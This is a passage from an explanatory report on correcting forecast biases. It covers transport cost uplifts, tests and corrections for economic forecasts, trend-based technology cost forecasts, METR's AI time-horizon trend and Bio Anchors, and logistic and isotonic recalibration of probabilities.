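Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few, and 20 to 30 similar ones enough for meaningful insights. De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence that 20 to 30 are enough. Small classes are risky, especially at the 80% level. A random class of ten projects has an 11% chance of including none above the true 80% level, in which case even the worst overrun in the class is too small an uplift. With 20 projects, that chance falls to about 1%. Even the 46 rail projects of 2004 left much uncertainty. If they had been a random sample, the 95% range for the true uplift at the 80% level would have run from about 50% to at least 68%.

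Projects in a larger class are usually less alike. The six British bridges and tunnels in the update had a mean overrun of 60%, while the international class of 117 had a mean of 28%. Oxford Global Projects found no statistically significant difference in cost overruns between the two classes, and the department uses the 28%. But with only six British projects, a test can easily miss a real difference. An analyst could instead move the British figure part of the way towards the international one, as in the partial correction described earlier, but the guidance uses one class or the other.

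For the same reason, De Reyck and colleagues criticise the update for testing one characteristic at a time. They suggest a model that considers project type, location and date together. They would also use British projects wherever there are enough, because approval stages are defined more consistently within Britain than across the world. The rail uplifts are based mainly on large new lines, so the department has separate rates for rail projects that cost less than £7 million.

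An expert panel went further in the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), concluding that optimism-bias estimates have little value unless they reflect each project's details, such as its geology, permissions and complexity. Flyvbjerg had warned against this kind of tailoring because planners who argue that their project is different can reintroduce the optimism. Tailoring should help if the adjustments come from measured differences between past projects, but so far the data support few such adjustments. In the update, budget size had no statistically significant relationship with overruns, and neither did planned duration once project type was taken into account.

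### Have overruns changed over time?

Flyvbjerg wanted the uplifts to stay in place until audits of completed projects showed that optimism was declining. That rule guards against premature claims of improvement, but it needs recent data. The rail class in the 2020 update covers projects from 1964 to 2011, and the road class goes back to 1954, with old and recent projects counted equally. Since the rail data end seven years after the uplifts were introduced, they contain little evidence about projects planned with the uplifts.

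The update pools the projects in each class and doesn't show whether overruns rose or fell. De Reyck and colleagues understood that Oxford Global Projects had studied changes over time, and they asked for the results. They also doubted the old uplift for IT projects at the earliest stage, which was 200%, compared with 69% in the new data. They thought the old figure might have become outdated or might never have been right. Five years later, the expert panel heard that some planners were still basing cost estimates on extremely old information, and it asked for evidence from recent projects.

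## Can the known biases of economic forecasters be used to improve their forecasts?

Economists can check a correction much sooner than transport planners can. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked American forecasters about output, prices and unemployment every quarter since 1968, and official figures show within a year or so how most of the answers turned out. By the early 1980s, economists had used such surveys to show that forecasters made predictable mistakes. But in later tests, correcting for these mistakes mostly failed to improve the forecasts, with interest rates as the main exception.

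### Three tests for predictable errors

Economists call a forecast rational if it makes full use of what the forecaster knew. The errors of rational forecasts should average zero, and no information available at the time should predict them. Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a test in 1969 that regresses outcomes on forecasts:

outcome = α + β × forecast + random error.

Rational forecasts have an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A slope below 1 means that when the forecast rises by one point, the outcome rises by less than one point on average, so the forecasts vary too much. The equation is the same as model output statistics with a single predictor, and it corrects forecasts in the same way. Suppose past inflation forecasts have an intercept of 0.6 and a slope of 0.7. A new forecast of 5% then becomes 0.6 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1%, a forecast of 1% becomes 1.3%, and a forecast of 2%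 stays the same.

In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated this equation for the US Congressional Budget Office's growth forecasts from 1976 to 2019. The slope was 0.94 for forecasts one year ahead but only 0.03 for forecasts three years ahead. At three years, high forecasts were no more likely than low ones to precede high growth, so the correction would replace all the three-year-ahead forecasts with nearly the same number.

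William Nordhaus's test, from 1987, looks at successive forecasts of the same event:

new revision = β × previous revision + random error.

A positive β means forecasters take in news too slowly, so one increase tends to be followed by another. If they raise their forecast of next year's growth from 2.0% to 2.4% and β is 0.5, they will probably raise it by another 0.2 points next time, and an analyst could move to 2.6% now. The test doesn't require outcomes, which is useful when the event is years away. But it cannot detect a constant bias, because a forecaster who is always one point too low may have no reason to revise.

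Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) use the latest revision to predict the error itself:

outcome − forecast = α + β × latest revision + random error.

A positive β again indicates underreaction, and a negative β indicates overreaction. Farmer and colleagues found a slope of 0.62 for forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US government debt three quarters ahead. Ignoring the intercept, if forecasters raise their forecast from 3% to 4%, the correction raises it to 4.62%. For economic growth four years ahead, the slope was −1.63. A slope below −1 means the budget office's revisions tended to go in the wrong direction.

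### Inflation forecasts since the 1970s

All three regressions describe past errors, and an analyst has to estimate them before using them. *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data* (Croushore, 2008) examined how an analyst who did this would have fared. It used median forecasts of inflation about a year ahead, made between 1971 and 2006, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the older Livingston Survey, which covers a wider range of economists.

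Over the whole period, the average error in each survey was almost exactly zero, but only because long runs of errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Inflation rose much higher in the 1970s than forecasters expected. In the 1990s, the professional forecasters overestimated inflation by an average of 0.7 percentage points. An economist who tested the Livingston forecasts in 1980 would have found a statistically significant bias and raised the next forecasts to correct for it, just before inflation began to fall faster than forecasters expected.

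At each date, Croushore calculated the average past error from the data available then and added it to the next forecast. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Survey and period | Uncorrected | Using all past errors | Using the last ten years | Using the last five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livingston, 1983–2006 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Professional Forecasters, 1978–2006 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

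Every correction made the forecasts worse. Shorter windows increased the errors less because they dropped the 1970s data sooner. Correcting for the slope as well as the intercept gave much worse results. Croushore also tried correcting only when the bias in the window was statistically significant. This increased the errors less, but typical errors (0.81–0.89 for Livingston and 1.12–1.18 for the professionals) were still higher than without any correction, because a bias had usually almost disappeared by the time it was statistically significant.

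None of the increases in the table is statistically significant, so the table is better evidence that correction failed to help than that it did harm. The gains in Croushore's 2026 tests, described earlier, weren't significant either.

Revisions to official statistics are another difficulty. The American government first put inflation in the year to early 1974 at 8.4% and then kept revising that figure for three decades. Even five-year averages of inflation moved by up to 0.7 percentage points between versions, as large as the bias of the 1990s. An analyst who measures past errors with today's figures may find a bias that nobody could have seen at the time.

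### Hindsight and real time

Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, ran a similar test at the Federal Reserve on 23 economic series. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters for output, prices and employment, and the Blue Chip survey, which starts in 1988 in their data, for interest rates. For each series they compared two versions of a correction. The in-sample version fits the regression to the whole record, including errors that came after the forecast being corrected. The out-of-sample version starts with 40 quarters of data and refits the regression every quarter, using only information forecasters could have had at the time.

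The table shows how much each correction reduced the mean squared error of average forecasts three quarters ahead. Negative numbers mean the correction made the forecasts worse. Even the in-sample figures can be negative, because Eva and Winkler fitted the regression to the whole record but left the first 40 quarters out of the score.

| Series | Average error, in sample | Average error, out of sample | Mincer-Zarnowitz, in sample | Mincer-Zarnowitz, out of sample | Latest revision, in sample | Latest revision, out of sample |
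|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | −2.5% | −41.6% | −6.1% | −47.6% | 3.4% | −2.3% |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | −0.8% | −7.3% | 1.3% | −4.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Real GDP growth | 0.6% | −4.0% | −0.4% | −15.3% | −0.5% | −11.9% |
| Unemployment | −0.1% | −2.9% | 4.8% | −4.1% | 0.3% | −25.1% |
| Federal funds rate | 12.1% | 6.1% | 13.4% | −0.7% | 21.9% | 20.3% |
| Ten-year government bonds | 32.3% | 29.5% | 33.7% | 5.4% | 2.5% | −0.1% |
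| Top-rated corporate bonds | 26.8% | 22.5% | 26.0% | −12.5% | 6.9% | 6.7% |

Adding the average past error made the forecasts worse for 11 of the 12 series on output, prices, employment and construction. Forecasts of the twelfth, industrial production, improved by less than 1%. The regression on revisions improved forecasts for three of the 12, but its gains could depend on a single episode. For consumer prices, the gains came mostly in 2021 and 2022, when forecasters were slow to recognise the surge in inflation, and the correction would have made forecasts worse between 2007 and 2020. For GDP, the correction failed during the pandemic. Forecasters cut their growth forecasts in 2020, the correction cut them further because forecasters had underreacted in the past, and the economy then recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts implied.

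For interest rates, however, correcting for the simple average error improved the forecasts of all eight rates, by 6–40%. For decades, forecasters had wrongly kept expecting rates to stop falling. But the eight rates tend to move together, so these successes are closer to evidence from one long episode than to eight separate confirmations. The same correction made forecasts 6–14% worse for all three of the gaps between rates that Eva and Winkler tested. That is what one would expect if the bias was in the general level of rates, because a bias common to two rates cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

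The bond results also show that a more flexible correction can do worse out of sample. For ten-year bonds, the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression looked slightly better in sample than correcting by the average error, but its out-of-sample gain was less than a fifth as large. The regression has to estimate a slope as well as an intercept, and the two are hard to separate using a few decades of steadily falling rates.

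One objection is that out-of-sample tests can miss a real bias because they estimate it from only part of the record. Eva and Winkler accept this, but they think it more likely that the biases changed over time. They also doubt that a past bias is of much use if nobody can use it to improve forecasts. Estimating the corrections from only the latest 40 quarters generally didn't help, because the extra noise outweighed the benefit of more recent data.

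Households' bias looked more durable. For two decades from about 1990, the average respondent to the University of Michigan's consumer survey expected more inflation than occurred. After 2020, inflation overtook expectations. Correcting for the average error reduced the mean squared error by 24% in sample but by only 3% out of sample. In a survey that began in 2013, the in-sample gain was 25%, but out of sample the correction made the forecasts 10% worse.

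The most dependable correction adjusted individual forecasts rather than the group average. If a forecaster was above the average last quarter, their next forecast tended to be too high, so the correction lowers it. This reduced the squared errors of individual professionals in all 23 series, by 1% to 21%, and those of individual households' inflation forecasts by 80–89%. The gains built up steadily over time. The correction relies only on forecasters' tendency to stray from the group, so it doesn't depend on which way the economy is moving. It does little for someone who already uses the group average.

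### When caution is worth the bias

A lasting bias does not prove that forecasters are making a mistake. The tests assume that forecasters want to minimise squared error, which counts a forecast two points too high the same as one two points too low. A forecaster whose clients complain more about disappointments than about pleasant surprises has good reason to aim low.

Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, developed a way to infer such preferences from the forecasts themselves. In one version, the cost of an error is

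w × error² if the outcome is above the forecast, and

(1 − w) × error² if it is below.

With w at one half, this is ordinary squared error. Otherwise, the forecaster minimises the expected cost by accepting an average error of

bias = (1 − 2w) × average absolute error.

If forecasting too high is twice as bad as forecasting too low by the same amount, w is one third and the best bias is a third of the average absolute error. A forecaster who misses by 3 points on average should aim about 1 point low.

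In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), the same economists applied the idea to 108 professional forecasters of American output growth, measured in current prices. Ninety forecast too little growth on average, and the mean error (actual growth minus forecast) was +0.6 points a year. Under squared error, which treats high and low misses of the same size as equally bad, the test rejected rationality for 29 forecasters, or 27%. When Elliott and colleagues allowed one kind of error to be worse than the other, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, the rate expected by chance. The estimates implied that forecasting too high was the worse mistake, though only a modest difference in how bad the two errors were was needed to explain the results.

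This is weaker support for rationality than it sounds. Many forecasters had answered only a few dozen surveys, and Elliott and colleagues warn that their test would often miss real irrationality in such short records. The freedom to choose w also makes the test easier to pass, because some value of w can account for any constant bias, so only other patterns in the errors can be evidence of irrationality.

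Removing a deliberate bias is still worthwhile for someone who wants the smallest squared error, but the correction should grow with uncertainty. If the typical miss doubles from 3 to 6 points in a recession, the best bias in the example doubles from 1 point to 2, and a constant correction estimated in calmer years removes only half of it. The bias will also change if the forecaster's incentives change. A client who shares the forecaster's dislike of disappointments shouldn't remove the bias.

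### Learning about a trend that keeps moving

Another possible explanation for the overestimates of interest rates is that forecasters were learning as quickly as the evidence allowed. Standard tests assume that forecasters already know the process that generates the data, but forecasters have to learn it, and they learn very slowly about trends that last for decades.

Farmer and colleagues model the short-term interest rate as a long-run level μ, which drifts, plus a temporary gap x, a fraction ρ of which survives each quarter. The forecast for h quarters ahead is

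forecast = μ + ρʰ × x.

Suppose the rate falls from 6% to 4%. A forecaster who thinks the fall is temporary, and that 76% of any gap survives each quarter, expects the rate to recover to about 5.3% after a year. If the fall is permanent and the rate stays at 4%, the error is −1.3 points. If the rate then falls again and the forecaster makes the same assumption, the error will again be negative. The forecaster can recognise a lasting decline only by watching rates for a long time, because temporary movements hide it from one quarter to the next.

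To see whether this could explain the record, Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who began in 1951 believing that most changes in interest rates were temporary, and who updated their beliefs correctly as the actual rates came in. Between 1981 and 2019, the simulated forecasters overestimated the rate a year ahead by 0.51 points on average, compared with 0.70 points for professional forecasters. They also underreacted to news, somewhat more than the professionals did.

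The match is partly built in, because Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the professionals' errors. It shows that careful learners could have made these mistakes, but it doesn't show that the professionals learned this way. The starting beliefs were at least plausible for 1951. The yield on the British government's perpetual bonds had stayed at or below 6% since 1727, and nobody had seen anything like the rise and fall of rates that came after 1951. In the simulation, forecasters who began with more open minds did no better, with typical errors of almost the same size.

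In this account, the sign of the bias depends on the direction of the trend. The simulated forecasters underestimated the long-run level while rates rose in the 1960s and 1970s, and overestimated it for most of the long decline that followed. An analyst who learned a correction from the first period would have raised the forecasts just as rates began to fall. A correction for slow learning can work for a long time, as it did for bond yields, but only while the trend continues and forecasters have not caught up with it.

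Forecasters sometimes correct their own mistakes within a few years. Croushore points out that the American economy's capacity to grow improved from 1996, but that the forecasters in the surveys didn't raise their estimates of it until 1999. In the meantime they thought the economy was overheating and predicted inflation that never came. A correction for that mistake would have been useful for about three years.

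### Adding the latest error

If biases come and go this quickly, a forecaster's average error over many years is a poor guide to the next one. Intercept correction instead uses only the most recent error. Clements and Hendry argue that economic models fail most badly when the average level of a variable shifts, for example after a change in policy. The model then misses by a similar amount every quarter until someone re-estimates it. Adding the latest error to the forecast corrects for the shift, even if no one knows what changed.

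The drawback is that this single error is noisy. Suppose a model's errors have been random, with no bias and a standard deviation of 1 point, until a sudden shift raises every outcome by 2 points. The table gives the expected squared error of forecasts one quarter ahead.

| Quarter after the shift | No correction | Adding the latest error | Adding the average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 6 | 5.25 |
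| Second | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Third | 5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fifth and later | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

No method helps in the first quarter, because the past errors contain no sign of the shift. Correcting by the latest error then adjusts for the whole shift at once, while correcting by the four-quarter average takes a year to adjust but is more accurate afterwards. When there is no shift to correct, intercept correction makes forecasts less accurate, raising the expected squared error from 1 to 2 with the latest error and to 1.25 with the average. In the British wage forecasts described earlier, the added noise outweighed the reduction in bias.

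An analyst can limit the harm from this correction by adding only part of the latest error. If errors average zero and successive errors have a correlation r, adding all of the latest error multiplies the expected squared error by 2(1 − r), which helps only when r is above 0.5. Adding the fraction r multiplies it by 1 − r², which never increases it if r is known. Farmer and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 in forecasts of the three-month interest rate one quarter ahead. At that correlation, adding 30% of the latest error would reduce the expected squared error by 9%. Adding all of it would increase the expected squared error by 40%, apart from any gain from removing an average bias.

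The correlation also has to be estimated, and the latest error may be old, since a forecaster looking three quarters ahead only knows the outcomes of forecasts made at least a year ago. Eva and Winkler tested this kind of partial correction out of sample. It reduced the squared error by about 12% for one measure of inflation and for housing starts, but it increased the error by 17% for consumer spending and made the forecasts worse for eight of the 12 series that were not interest rates.

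## When should a fitted trend replace expert judgment?

The corrections described so far all adjust an existing forecast. A statistician can instead discard the forecast and extrapolate from past data on the quantity being forecast. This removes the forecaster's bias, but it requires a past trend and fails when that trend breaks. The best tests of the method come from technologies with falling costs.

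### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft costs, proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In symbols, Wright's law is

c = c₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−w),

where Z is the total amount produced so far, and c₀ and Z₀ are today's cost and total. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Moore's law began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters use a general version, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year:

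c = c₀ × e^(−μt).

Solar power shows how Moore's law and Wright's law are related. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) estimates μ at 0.124, or a fall of about 12% a year. Solar output grew by 44% a year for three decades, or 0.365 a year in natural logarithms. If cumulative production grew at the same rate, w is 0.124/0.365, or 0.34, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 21%. Starting from $57 per megawatt-hour in 2020, both laws then predict about $16 in 2030. But if growth in cumulative production slows to 20% a year, Wright's law predicts $31, while Moore's law still predicts $16.

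Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted every law to the earlier data and predicted the later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind because production had usually grown exponentially. A law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors differed far less between the remaining laws than between technologies.

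They also made a real forecast. Using data that ended in 2009, they expected household solar power to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, which corresponds to about 4 cents from large plants. Way and colleagues use a global average of 5.7 cents for that year and cite other estimates of 4.0 and 4.9 cents, so the forecast was close but slightly too optimistic.

### How large an error to expect

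Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how accurate a Moore's law forecast should be. They assume that the logarithm of cost falls by μ each year, plus or minus a random shock with standard deviation K, and that the shocks accumulate. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and subtracts the average annual fall over the past m years. For a forecast h years ahead, the variance of the error is

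K²(h + h²/m).

The first term comes from the h future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, whose annual rate has a variance of K²/m. An error in that rate recurs every year, so its contribution to the forecast variance grows with h². The second term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the record.

With K = 0.15, m = 10 and h = 5, the variance is 0.0225 × 7.5, or 0.169, and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the typical error is a factor of about 1.5. In 2013, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt and had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year. The central forecast for 2018 would have been $0.50 per watt, with about a two-thirds chance of a cost between $0.33 and $0.75 and an 11% chance that modules would be no cheaper than in 2013.

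Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with h as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. One year's shock tended to carry over into the next, and the formula agreed with the data once they allowed for this. In the example, allowing for this and for estimating K from only ten years of data raises the typical error to a factor of about 1.8. Longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they tested. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead.

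### Solar forecasts compared with the outcome

Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams produced them using integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and climate together and help guide climate policy. The table converts the annual rates into costs, with 2010 set to 100. The trend of about 10% a year is the long-run rate at which the cost of solar power has fallen, measured partly with later data.

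| Source | Annual fall | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 54 |
| Long-run trend | about 10% | 35 |
| Outcome | 15% | 20 |

Solar systems ended up costing about a quarter of the average projection and a little over half of the trend forecast. The trend forecast's error was within the expected range. In logarithms, it was −0.57, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.67 for K = 0.15 and ten years of data.

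The projections were scenarios, not intended as forecasts. Even so, the table includes those with the most aggressive climate policies. Way and colleagues blame the limits that modellers imposed, such as a minimum cost. Solar costs have since fallen below many of these minimums. Each limit could only slow the projected progress, so the errors all had the same sign. Human forecasters may also have a reason to be cautious. The energy researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, although solar costs did fall that much.

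*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert and trend forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The trend forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the expert forecasts were, and their ranges contained the actual costs much more often. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Government policies had sped up progress across the energy sector, so the six results are not independent evidence that trend forecasts are usually too cautious.

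### Selected technologies and reversed causation

Solar power may have been chosen as an example because it succeeded, which would make fitted trends look more reliable than they are. Way and colleagues acknowledge that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The cost of capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and factories has not fallen in 50 years, and the cost of nuclear power has risen. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that had shown no statistically significant improvement. They based this choice on each technology's full record, including years a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Their test therefore measures how well trends predict progress in technologies that did keep improving, which makes the method look safer than it would have been in practice.

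Expert judgment has also failed on technologies that did not improve. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades. A fitted trend can at least be flat or rising. The danger is in assuming that a new technology's cost will fall because solar power's did.

Reverse causation is a problem mainly for Wright's law. Production may make a technology cheaper, but a cheaper technology also sells more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American military production in the Second World War to separate these effects. The government ordered tanks and aircraft because it needed them, regardless of changes in their cost. They found that about half of the fall in costs came from production experience and half from general progress over time.

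If the same split applied to solar power and production grew more slowly, the 2030 forecast would be about $22, between the $16 forecast by Moore's law and the $31 forecast by Wright's law. If production keeps growing at its old rate, the direction of causation does not affect the forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so averaging their forecasts gives little protection against a change in the trend.

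### METR's time-horizon trend

Across all the questions with known outcomes in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than a rule that extended the current trend, and the group's median forecast did not beat it either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. AI test scores can change much faster, and a line fitted to the MATH records from before Minerva's sudden jump would have predicted later scores badly.

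METR's time horizon was designed to give a steadier measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it from 228 software tasks. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it relies on an expert's figure instead. It then runs an AI system on the tasks and fits

ln(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂(t),

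where p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person t minutes. If α is 4 and β is 0.5, the system has an even chance of completing a task of 256 minutes, so its 50% time horizon is a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is only 37 minutes. As METR (2026) stresses, the figure measures how much human work a system can replace, and AI systems usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

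The horizons lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates, so the trend is a version of Moore's law. METR's original study, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) used revised tasks and estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.8 hours. The table extends both trends from that point.

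| Rule | 50% horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 33 hours |
| Outcome | about 40 hours |

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Compared with that outcome, the faster trend was too low by a factor of only 1.2, and the slower one by a factor of 2.5. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the start and end points are not strictly comparable. As described earlier, most human forecasters were too low on the related 80% measure. Extending the trend worked well only for someone who had chosen to ignore the data from before 2023, whereas Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer records are better would have supported including it.

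The measurements themselves can hide errors. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (April 2026), Donahue used other test scores to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's next model. But METR left systems with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows the same rule in its own projections. Such a rule excludes unreliable values, but it can also conceal an acceleration.

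### Reasons the trend could mislead

A constant doubling time does not necessarily mean that AI ability is improving at a constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI ability had risen steadily, the horizon should have grown more slowly after passing 30 minutes, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

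A close fit is also poor evidence that growth will continue. In METR's original data, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, yet *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a competing explanation for the same data. The early part of an S-shaped curve can look exponential too, and the difference may not be visible until growth slows.

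The largest disagreement is about what the trend measures. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest update, which added work that requires judgment. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A forecaster could predict METR's measure almost perfectly and still greatly overestimate what AI can do in an ordinary research job.

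### How one wrong rate can bias a whole forecast

Some AI forecasts multiply several trends together, and an error in one can determine whether the forecast is too early or too late. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated when developers would be able to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as a human. It used human brains and evolution to estimate the computation required, then projected the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Its central forecast was in the 2050s.

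The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these assumptions with later data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The main error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at 30% a year and which later data put at about 200%. The waiting time in such a model is

years = log(total increase needed) / log(annual growth factor).

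For a simplified example, suppose AGI requires a trillion times the effective compute of 2020.

| Assumptions | Annual growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| All rates corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting one rate removes 8.5 of the 9.9 excess years. Subtracting a fixed number of years instead would not be adequate, because the delay depends on the size of the increase being forecast. For a millionfold increase, the original assumptions would be only about five years too slow.

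Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, equivalent to progress of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, expecting slower progress on a broader task than on a narrow test that researchers could target directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this test. Cotra had warned that the report spent less time on this rate than on any other input.

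When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its forecast for AGI moved to about 2030. The errors in the inputs could be measured years before the error in the final date, which is still unknown because AGI has not arrived.

### Capabilities with no past score

Forecasters cannot fit a trend to a capability that AI does not yet have. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. But Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from other tasks, so a forecaster who only extends existing abilities will underestimate that value. A table of AI's important abilities published in 2016 did not include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation, so extending every trend in it would have missed the main developments of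 the next decade.

Erdil instead asks what a task should require. Evolution produced the human brain, so finding algorithms as good as the brain's should take at most about 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers may already have used as many as 10³⁰. If each tenfold step between these numbers is equally likely to succeed, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the 15 steps and gives a 20% chance of human-level AI. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can also make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

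This kind of reasoning can include abilities that no trend would reveal, but nobody can test it on thousands of past cases, as Farmer and Lafond did with their forecasting method. It could also err in either direction, since a task may have requirements the forecaster has overlooked. In Bio Anchors, though, the speculative estimates of the computation required have held up better so far than the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra took from data.

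Energy researchers have tested a compromise for technologies too new to have a cost record, in which experts described the technology, which they could do reliably, and the cost forecast came from data. In a 2024 study, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology was and how much each project had to be customised, then used the rate of cost reduction from older technologies with similar ratings. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100% for wind and two kinds of solar power.

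## How are the probabilities of individuals and crowds recalibrated?

When a capability has no past scores to extrapolate from, forecasters can still give a probability that AI will reach it by a given date. An analyst can use resolved questions to learn a recalibration, which is a rule that turns stated probabilities into corrected ones. Most recalibration corrects forecasts that are overconfident or underconfident. It doesn't correct probabilities that are consistently too high or consistently too low, and on AI questions it can make that bias worse.

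### Slope and intercept

The commonest method, logistic recalibration, works in log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

The analyst picks the intercept a and slope b that would have given the highest probability to the outcomes of past questions. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling. A slope above 1 corrects underconfidence by moving every forecast away from 50%, and a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by moving them towards 50%. The intercept moves all forecasts up if it is positive and down if it is negative.

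| Stated | b = 2, a = 0 | b = 0.5, a = 0 | b = 1, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 75% | 96% |

Without an intercept, recalibration leaves a 50% forecast at 50% whatever the slope, and it moves forecasts above and below 50% in opposite directions. Changing the slope therefore can't correct a 50% forecast for events that happen 73% of the time.

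### How many resolved questions does it take?

The main alternative, isotonic regression, assumes only that a higher stated probability should never receive a lower corrected one. The analyst sorts past questions by stated probability and finds how often the events happened at each level. Wherever that frequency falls as the stated probability rises, the analyst merges the neighbouring levels. Here are both methods applied to 100 invented questions:

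| Stated | Events that happened | Isotonic | Logistic (a = 0.18, b = 1.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 of 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 9 of 20 | 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 7 of 20 | 40% | 55% |
| 70% | 16 of 20 | 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 19 of 20 | 95% | 93% |

Events given 30% happened more often (9 of 20) than events given 50% (7 of 20), so isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both a probability of 16/40, or 40%. Isotonic regression can fit patterns that a logistic curve cannot, such as overconfidence only above 80%, but it also fits noise. Seven events instead of the expected ten is ordinary random variation in a group of 20 events given 50%.

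The amount of data each method needs can be estimated roughly by assuming that the forecasts are close to calibrated and the questions are independent. Estimating an intercept alone with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 questions if the forecasts are near 50%, and about 44 if they are near 10%, because rare events carry less information. Estimating a slope with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 50 questions if half the forecasts are at 20% and half at 80%. Isotonic regression needs about 340 questions in total to estimate all five levels in the table, each to within a standard error of 5 percentage points.

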